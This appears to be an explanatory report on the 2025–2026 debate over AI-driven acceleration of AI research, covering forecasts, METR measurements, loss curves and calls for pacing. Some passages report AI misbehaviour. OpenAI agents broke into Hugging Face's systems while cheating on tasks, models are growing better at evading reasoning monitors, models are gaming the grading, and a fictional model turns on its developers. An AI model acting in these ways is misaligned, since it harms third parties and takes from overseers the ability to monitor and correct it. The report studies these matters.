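Tasks that AI can't do are another possible bottleneck. If people must still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, the whole project can go at most ten times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. The usual reply is that better AI would shrink the human share. Cutting it from 10% to 5% and then 2.5% would raise the limit from 10 times to 20 and then 40. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by separating efficiency, which gets more research out of each chip, from capability, which shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. More copies of the same AI don't remove the human bottleneck, so the outcome depends partly on how fast capability improves, and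 nobody has measured that rate well enough to settle the question.

Some processes also take time no matter how many researchers work on them. A large training run can last three months or more. Developers can improve an existing model between runs, and better training methods can shorten the runs, but Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much time this would save. Data is less of an obstacle in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check a model's attempts, than in biology, where an experiment may take weeks.

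These objections are stronger against an explosion that lasts for years than against a burst of faster progress. AI could double or triple the pace of research even with a severe bottleneck, and that would matter a great deal to a laboratory whose rival is three months behind.

### AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project turned these ideas into a month-by-month story, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over its approach to safety, wanted forecasts concrete enough for people to check. *AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. It uses a "progress multiplier" to measure how much AI speeds up research. A multiplier of 1.5 means the company's algorithms improve as much in one week as they would in a week and a half without AI. Algorithms account for about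 half of AI progress, so total progress is only about 25% faster.

| Date in the scenario | What happens | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI agents appear but are unreliable | |
| Early 2026 | OpenBrain uses its Agent-1 model to automate coding | 1.5 |
| Late 2026 | A cheaper version of Agent-1 disrupts junior programming jobs | About 2 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 nearly matches the best human research engineers | 3 |
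| March 2027 | AI can do all of the company's coding | Higher still |
| Around the end of 2027 | Superintelligence | |

OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research because it wants to beat both its American competitors and China. In mid-2026 the Chinese government, with about 12% of the world's AI computing power, starts to merge the country's AI companies into one project, which is about six months behind. Chinese spies think they can steal an American model only once, so China's leaders have to choose between taking Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model that will be harder to steal. They wait, and steal Agent-2 in early 2027.

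Late that year, OpenBrain's staff find signs that their newest model is working against them, while the Chinese project is only about two months behind. In one ending, the committee in charge decides that it can't risk stopping, and the AI later kills nearly everyone. In the other, the committee slows down and keeps control. The scenario is fiction, so it isn't evidence that leaders would choose this way. But it shows how a fast takeoff and a close rival could lead to the strongest claim about racing, that nobody can risk slowing down.

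Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year for superintelligence to arrive, but their medians were somewhat later. Many readers mistakenly took 2027 as the date by which it would probably arrive. Kokotajlo and colleagues also thought the events of 2027 could plausibly take five times as long, or a fifth as long. Davidson and Houlden roughly calculated that there was about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the one in the scenario.

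In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the forecast of $18 billion. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%. AI had also sped up research less than they had expected. The leading American companies were at most about two months apart, closer than in the scenario.

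At 65% of the original speed, the takeoff would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly, so they moved their estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By then, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was the early 2030s. They were grading their own predictions, and the figure of about 65% depends on how they combined them. Counting every prediction equally gives a median of 84%, partly because nearly half the predictions concerned computing power.

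### AI as normal technology

The best-known statement of the opposite view came out in the same month. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades. They distinguish four stages, each with its own limits on speed:

- **Invention.** Researchers develop new methods. Much of the knowledge that AI would need is unwritten, and in fields such as medicine nobody can gather it quickly or safely by trial and error.
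- **Product development.** Companies turn methods into products that people can rely on. Self-driving cars worked in demonstrations many years before they carried paying passengers without a driver.
- **Adoption.** People and firms start using the products. In August 2024 about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up no more than 3.5% of working hours.
- **Diffusion.** Organisations and laws change to make good use of the technology. Electric motors did little for factories until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them, which took decades.

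Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer policies that build resilience, which means preparing to withstand harm whatever its source. These include better computer security, stronger defences against disease, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They also want governments to pay for research that reduces the uncertainty. Someone who expects a sudden takeoff may instead want a few licensed companies to control the most powerful models. Narayanan and Kapoor think such limits would be hard to enforce, would concentrate power and would leave society dependent on a few systems.

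Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies race to the bottom on safety. Steamboat operators and meatpackers did so in the nineteenth century because others bore the harm from accidents, until regulation stopped them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation to work for AI products too, though their argument excludes military uses. Regulation that follows accidents works only if the accidents are survivable and leave enough time to pass laws.

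Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest evidence concerns the wider economy, but an intelligence explosion could begin inside a few companies. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be among the first work that AI automates, because it is mostly digital, its results are often easy to measure, and the companies that build the models already know the work. A laboratory can use a model to write code without waiting for hospitals or courts to adopt AI. The two views conflict directly only if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the limits on invention as well as those on diffusion. If they are right only about diffusion, superintelligence could arrive in a world that has barely adapted to earlier AI.

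### Two studies from 2025

METR, formerly called ARC Evals, published two studies in 2025 that people on both sides cited. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the time horizon. Researchers timed skilled people on most of 170 tasks, largely in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models released since 2019. For each model, they fitted a curve showing how its success rate fell as tasks got longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

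The horizon had doubled about every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. It nearly always succeeded at tasks that took people under four minutes and rarely at those that took more than four hours. At the same rate, the horizon would reach a working month after about eight more doublings, or four and a half years. Kokotajlo and colleagues relied on this kind of trend in their forecasts.

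But a one-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do any hour of a programmer's work. At an 80% success rate, the horizons were about a fifth as long. The tasks also had clear goals that a computer could usually check, and models did worse on messier tasks. The people METR timed were new to each problem, so they needed longer than someone who already knew the code would.

METR's second study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), tested how AI affected real work. Sixteen programmers chose 246 tasks in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers expected AI to save them 24% of their time, but tasks took 19% longer when they were allowed to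 use it (margin of error 2% to 39%). Afterwards, they still thought it had made them 20% faster.

Sceptics cited the trial as a sign that impressive test scores did not carry over to real work. But it was small, and it covered the conditions in which AI was least useful, with experts working on code they knew very well, to standards that nobody had fully written down. Many of them also had little practice with Cursor. The trial does not show that AI slowed programmers in general or slowed AI research.

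The two findings are compatible, because AI could make fast progress on self-contained tasks and still be a poor assistant to an expert in a familiar project. The trial's more lasting lesson is that people can be wrong about whether AI is helping them. Lifland and Kokotajlo cite a survey of Anthropic staff whose median estimate was that AI doubled their coding speed, and the same kind of error could affect those answers. The AI Futures Project conceded that it had set its estimate for early 2025 too high because METR had not yet published the trial.

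Both studies measured models from early 2025 or before, which developers have since replaced several times, so neither is a guide to what AI can do at the end of 2026.

### What each side expected of 2026

*AI 2027* contains many dated predictions for 2026, and Lifland and Kokotajlo later named the ones they would watch. The sceptics expected the important changes to take decades, so they gave few figures for any single year. Their column in the table therefore lists what their arguments imply for 2026, using Erdil's argument for research and Narayanan and Kapoor's for everything else.

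| Subject | *AI 2027* | Gradual change |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Algorithms improve 50% faster early in the year and about twice as fast by the end | AI helps with coding, but a shortage of computing power for experiments limits the gain |
| Coding tasks | Models complete tasks of about three working weeks, with 80% success, by the end of the year | Test scores keep rising, with a smaller effect on real work |
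| The leading company | Annualised revenue of $55 billion and a value of $2.5 trillion | Sales depend on how quickly organisations find reliable uses |
| Jobs | Turmoil for junior programmers and a protest by 10,000 people in Washington | Tasks change within jobs, and few occupations disappear |
| The economy | The stock market rises 30% | No sudden jump in productivity |
| Rivalry | The leader's nearest competitors are months behind, and China merges its AI companies | Methods spread quickly, so nobody keeps a large lead |

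## 2026: what measurements show about the speed of progress

Forecasters in 2025 had to guess how much AI would speed up its own development. By December 2026, laboratories and outside researchers had published several measurements of the pace of AI progress, which differed widely. OpenAI's models were getting better at predicting text about seven times as fast as before. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. A public index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate since late 2024.

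### Predicting the next word

In pretraining, a frontier model learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. Developers then train it further, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's successful attempts at tasks. Pretraining loss measures only how well the first stage went.

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how a model's loss is calculated. The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". After doing this for every token in a text the model has not seen, the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. This average is the loss, which would be 0 for a perfect predictor.

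In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist reported the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. He argues that progress in prediction, which these losses measure, is the key to understanding progress in AI. He acknowledges that the figures help competitors see where OpenAI stands, so publishing them gave up a small advantage. The table combines the losses given in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and 虎嗅网's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). The middle column converts each loss into a typical probability (the geometric mean).

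| Loss | Typical probability given to the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative abilities, which OpenAI expects but has not yet seen |

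The figure of seven comes from METR. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted the losses of 13 OpenAI models against their release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss falls by 0.022 a year along the first line and by 0.156 a year along the second, 7.1 times as fast. The researchers left an even better unreleased model out of the fit. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

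The ratio is large partly because the earlier rate was low. If loss had fallen by 0.044 per year before 2026, the same progress in 2026 would have been a 3.5-fold speedup. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at prediction than GPT-4, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, scored about the same as GPT-5.5 from April 2026. Some of the fall in loss in 2026 therefore only brought OpenAI back to a level it had already reached.

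In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, thinks most of the acceleration may be OpenAI catching up. In this account, OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and used two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep line should flatten when the backlog runs out. The published losses can't rule this out, because they cover one company and less than a year of fast progress.

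The measurement may also be inaccurate. After GPT-4, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a newer model could score no better than GPT-4 even if it was better at predicting the same text. In that case, progress between 2023 and 2025 was faster, and the break in 2026 smaller, than they look. According to Mowshowitz, Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

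Nobody knows how low loss can go, either. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this among the problems that Pachocki himself acknowledges. Loss has a floor because even a perfect reader could not predict all of a text. Suppose the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.6. Then going from 0.99 to 0.91 removed about a fifth of the avoidable error, while going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of it. Equal steps in loss may therefore bring very unequal gains in ability. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, and that is a good reason to doubt anyone's predictions for 0.68.

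### What happens after pretraining

Loss also does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference in scores came from reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into a single number. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. For models without such reasoning, the rate was 6 points a year. Those 22 points therefore equal more than a year and a half of progress at the recent rate, with almost no change in loss.

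Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much of this progress does not show up in loss. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, newer models outperformed older ones with the same loss. This improvement was 52% as fast as improvement among the best such models (range 35% to 75%). About half the progress in these models therefore came from something other than better prediction. The split may differ at frontier laboratories, which use different methods and have different budgets.

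The public index shows one acceleration, in 2024, and no second break in 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. On December 5, METR researchers hypothesized that the mismatch arises because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The researchers presented this as a preliminary note, with less review than METR's usual research.

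An index measures progress in arbitrary units, so a steady gain of 14 points a year doesn't mean that AI becomes more useful by the same amount each year. It also leaves out models that laboratories keep to themselves, and those models matter most if AI is speeding up research.

### Longer tasks

METR's time horizons are easier to interpret because they express ability as the length of a task. In 2025 METR found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. An update in early 2026, which *METR Time Horizons* discusses, put the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months. At that rate, the horizon grows about 10-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold.

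Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of around 50 minutes. If the horizon doubled every seven months from then on, the best model of November 2026 would have a horizon of just under seven hours. If it doubled every three and a half months, the figure would be about 53 hours. These are extrapolations, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the real figure has become difficult to measure. Researchers need tasks that the model fails about half the time, and they need to time skilled people on those tasks, which means paying someone for a week each time they time a week-long task.

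A long horizon on test tasks may also exaggerate what a model can do at work. According to METR's *Notes*, a list of its smaller studies, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. That result is from March 2026 and covers older models. But the reason for it is likely to last, since an automatic test checks whether code works, while a maintainer also cares whether others can read it and build on it.

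### Writing code and doing research

Laboratories often describe how much AI helps them by how much code it writes. In its 2026 report on recursive self-improvement, Anthropic said that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI. But research can speed up less than code output does. If a researcher used to spend 40% of the week writing code and AI now writes all of it instantly, the other 60% of the work still takes as long as before, so research goes at most 1.7 times as fast.

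Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argued in July that the eightfold increase in code still implies that each Anthropic researcher gets more than twice as much done. His estimate depends on how well code can substitute for other work. If research needed code and everything else in fixed proportions, and coding took half of people's time, they could use only twice as much code even if coding took no time. An eightfold increase therefore suggests either that people are using code in place of other work or that much of the extra code is worth little. Under a common economic assumption, in which 1% more code gives 0.5% more research, eight times as much code gives 2.8 times as much research. Others at METR disagreed with him. One commenter said that their company could now test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

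OpenAI has published a figure for whole tasks instead of lines of code. According to 虎嗅网, its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in March and 46% in October. That is fast progress, but the October figure implies a time horizon of a few hours on these tasks, far short of the two days that METR's trend would suggest, so OpenAI's tasks are probably messier than METR's.

Staff surveys are weak evidence about the speed of progress, since the programmers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged whether AI was helping them. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that a survey of employees provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

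### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR then tried to measure the pace of research directly. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

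METR relied on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which includes unreleased models. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made about two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of it at the time of the study, and that other factors were more important in late 2025. If 80% of the extra 0.9 came from AI, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one.

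*AI 2027* assumed that algorithms supply half of all progress. On that assumption, an overall pace of 1.7 requires algorithms to improve about 2.4 times as fast as they would without AI. In the scenario, this multiplier is about 2 in late 2026 and 3 in January 2027. By this rough calculation, Anthropic was slightly ahead of the scenario, whose authors had judged real progress to be well behind it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the lead at several months.

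However, the estimate is fragile. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

The best alternative explanation comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), by another pseudonymous writer. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. AI agents were too weak in 2024 for anyone to credit them with the first speedup, so the second may just be the same change in training methods reaching Anthropic later. The leading edge of the whole industry did not speed up twice, which fits METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all companies. If the cause was a one-off change in method, progress should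 continue in a straight line at the new rate, but if AI is speeding up research, as in METR's account, the line should keep getting steeper.

METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so METR may have stronger evidence than it could publish. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Competition therefore limits what outsiders can learn about the speed of progress, even when a company gives investigators access. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

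The result matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for models that could compress two years of progress into one. In a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

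### Algorithms and chips

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that better algorithms had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. The supply of chips therefore limits progress less than it would if progress depended mainly on bigger training runs. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Biden's 2023 order required companies to report training runs above that level, so a rule of that kind would have missed many of the models it was meant to catch.

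Outside estimates also suggest that algorithms are improving faster than the chip supply is growing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency increases about sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

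This weakens one argument for gradual progress, since slower growth in chip supply need not slow AI down by as much. But it doesn't show that laboratories could keep up the pace with no new chips. They find better algorithms by running experiments, and Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Gains from better algorithms are also hard to separate from gains from more computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a method that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones 4 times as efficient. A company that finds such a method and then buys more chips will measure a gain in algorithmic efficiency without any new idea. Davidson accepts that this makes an intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips less likely, but thinks the effect is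 small if companies measure their progress every few months, as he guesses they do.

Existing chips can also do more research than one would expect from their number. Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026) estimated that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over the year to mid-2026. Newer chips account for much of the increase, and Epoch AI expects growth to slow.

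### The leap in mathematics

The clearest sudden change of 2026 was in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, which the LessWrong user djbinder published in early December, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. In the best-known result, an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and 虎嗅网 reports that Lean's community confirmed it.

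Djbinder found no evidence that AI was mostly finding counterexamples, which can be easier than proving a theorem because a single case is enough. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

A burst like this can happen even if a model's ability rises steadily. Suppose many problems are slightly too hard for people. The model solves none of them for years, then can solve a large number within months once it passes the best mathematicians. The pace might then fall as it runs out of problems it can solve, or continue if its ability keeps rising. Steady progress on one scale can therefore look abrupt on another, which is why OpenAI's loss could go from 0.91 to 0.76 without anyone predicting the effect on mathematics.

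Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a formal proof quickly and with little computing power. A model can make thousands of attempts in training and learn from the ones that succeed, and its users can trust a finished proof without being able to follow it. AI research has some of the same advantages, since a computer can measure loss automatically. Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. But testing an idea about training requires training a model, so the feedback is clear but much slower than in mathematics, and the value of some ideas only becomes apparent after very expensive training runs.

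### Work that a computer can't grade

The evidence from 2026 is much less dramatic for work that needs human judgement. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly equal on Epoch AI's benchmark index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, though.

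This was a small test at one organisation, and the best model, which averaged 82%, was not far short. More importantly, two models with equal benchmark scores were 17 points apart at real work. A fast rise in benchmark scores may therefore be a poor guide to how fast a model is improving as a researcher.

An earlier Epoch AI analysis also suggests that progress is fastest where developers concentrate their training. Epoch AI examined four measures for signs of acceleration, and three sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models must solve in five attempts without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at conditions like these.

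Whether other fields follow mathematics therefore depends on how much ability carries over from work that computers can check to work they can't. Pachocki's argument implies that much of it will carry over, because better prediction improves everything built on it. The failures in Epoch AI's test were mostly failures of judgement, such as not knowing which result matters. These are hard to correct automatically because somebody has to decide what the right answer was. A laboratory could still automate much of AI research before solving this problem, with people choosing the questions and AI doing the rest.

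### Small effects on the economy

The American economy showed little sign of any of this. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the stock market boom. The first figure is small because most of the money goes on imports. Furman called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

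The AI companies' own sales grew much faster. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Growth in the total sped up largely because Anthropic came to account for more of it. Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, and neither company's own growth had sped up.

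A leap in capability can take years to affect output, partly because much of what AI did best in 2026 has no price. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds almost nothing to GDP, however much it is worth to mathematicians. Fast growth from a small base is also hard to see, since $100 billion in revenue is less than 0.1% of world output.

The most important reason is that most work consists of many connected tasks. Suppose AI halves the cost of tasks that make up a tenth of the economy, and a fifth of firms adopt it in the first year. The saving is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1% of output. If a far better model did the same tasks at no cost, but no more firms adopted it, the saving would be only 2%. Faster adoption would help more than an even better model, and so would AI that could do more kinds of work. Adoption depends on contracts, training, law and trust, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025.

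Furman's figures support the view that AI spreads slowly, but they are weak evidence of how fast it is improving, because a laboratory can double its pace of research without visibly affecting productivity elsewhere. Christiano's 2018 test of takeoff speed, which uses world output, would not register such a speedup until AI could do enough of the economy's work to raise growth to about 19% a year.

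### How the forecasters moved

METR's assessment surprised several close observers. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, and moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. The evidence on whether an intelligence explosion would follow is weaker, because METR's data mostly concern whether more capable models supply more research labour, and the returns to research, *r*, remain uncertain.

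Forecasts of when AI will do nearly all AI research also moved earlier. In February 2026, Kwa used a simple model to predict that AI would do 99% of it in about 2032. In November, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This extrapolation assumes that the last parts of the job are no harder to automate than the first.

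The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast for superintelligence in 2026, mainly because of mathematics. Earlier in the year he would have put it at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. That month, Leopold Aschenbrenner told investors that 2027 could bring roughly three years' worth of AI progress, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Is Now Building Itself*. His hedge fund bets on AI and had just lost 65% in a quarter, so he had reason to want investors to believe this.

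Sceptics changed their views less. Naam (2026) set out the case against recursive self-improvement in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* in September, before METR published its findings. Ege Erdil, one of the best-known sceptics, debated the subject on Patel's podcast three weeks after the findings came out (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, November 2026). He gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median forecast for full automation was 2040.

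Christiano told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. He worries that developers reward models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. If he is right, most measurements of AI progress have the same weakness, because they also depend on scores.

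## July to mid-September 2026: rival laboratories ask to be slowed down

In July 2026, employees of competing AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 people had signed by mid-September. Pacing means deliberately slowing improvement in frontier capabilities without stopping development. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies thought they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. It says society might need "the option to buy time".

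The employees asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. This was a smaller request than the one in the 2023 open letter, which called for a six-month pause when nobody had a way to verify one. They wanted the means of slowing down to exist first, so someone could sign even if they thought it was too early to use them.

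They wanted government help because each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, made the stronger claim in a comment on the statement's website that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

Many of the signatories were senior figures. They included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI; and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, all of whom had a large say in how fast their own companies moved. Ilya Sutskever, who by then ran his own company, warned that pacing would work only if countries did it together, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

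John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. In a stag hunt, a public statement lets each laboratory know the other's view and know that the other knows its view. He also wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

### OpenAI's accident and its chief scientist's warning

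That summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on their tasks. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Curi and colleagues reported that OpenAI responded by pausing parts of its frontier-model development.

On September 6, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Pachocki, 2026).

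Much of Pachocki's worry was about monitoring. A reasoning model writes out steps before it answers, and OpenAI checks those steps for signs that the model is pursuing something it shouldn't. The company tries not to reward or penalise what the model writes there, so that training gives it no direct reason to hide a bad plan. Pachocki reported that this check was becoming less reliable. The written steps are now mixed with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down.

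He thought the best argument for quickly training much smarter models was that people would need powerful AI to protect computer systems from other AI. But he said this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

Pachocki also said that OpenAI was steering its research towards recursive self-improvement because it believed this was "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". He added that he did not mean that greatly accelerating such research, especially in the short term, was the right thing for researchers to do collectively. This is a collective action problem, because the choice that seems necessary for OpenAI is one its own chief scientist would not recommend to the field.

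Other parts of the essay make the choice look less forced. Pachocki said that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics if it focused on that, but that it prioritized self-improvement and automated alignment research because they seemed more urgent. Mowshowitz, in *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, would have preferred AI that was better at mathematics or medicine and worse at improving itself, and blamed competition for OpenAI's priorities. Pachocki also promised that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". If the company can do that, then it can slow down alone, though at a disadvantage.

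He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety standards, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Meanwhile, OpenAI would build an automated AI researcher and use it to work on alignment.

On the same day, OpenAI published figures on how far that work had got. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, reported that the company's research staff were getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day they worked themselves. The median researcher had used coding agents only modestly at the start of the year, but by mid-August was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest tenth used more than $7,000 a day. These figures measure the amount of work the agents did, not its value, but they show that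 OpenAI was rapidly expanding the kind of research its chief scientist wanted the field to be careful with. Two days later, the company revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

### A resignation at Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on September 8. He wrote in a post that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post had 172 million views by the time Mok (2026) wrote *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*.

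Coxon also said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote. He said many executives and senior researchers toned down their words for the press but expressed their fear in private.

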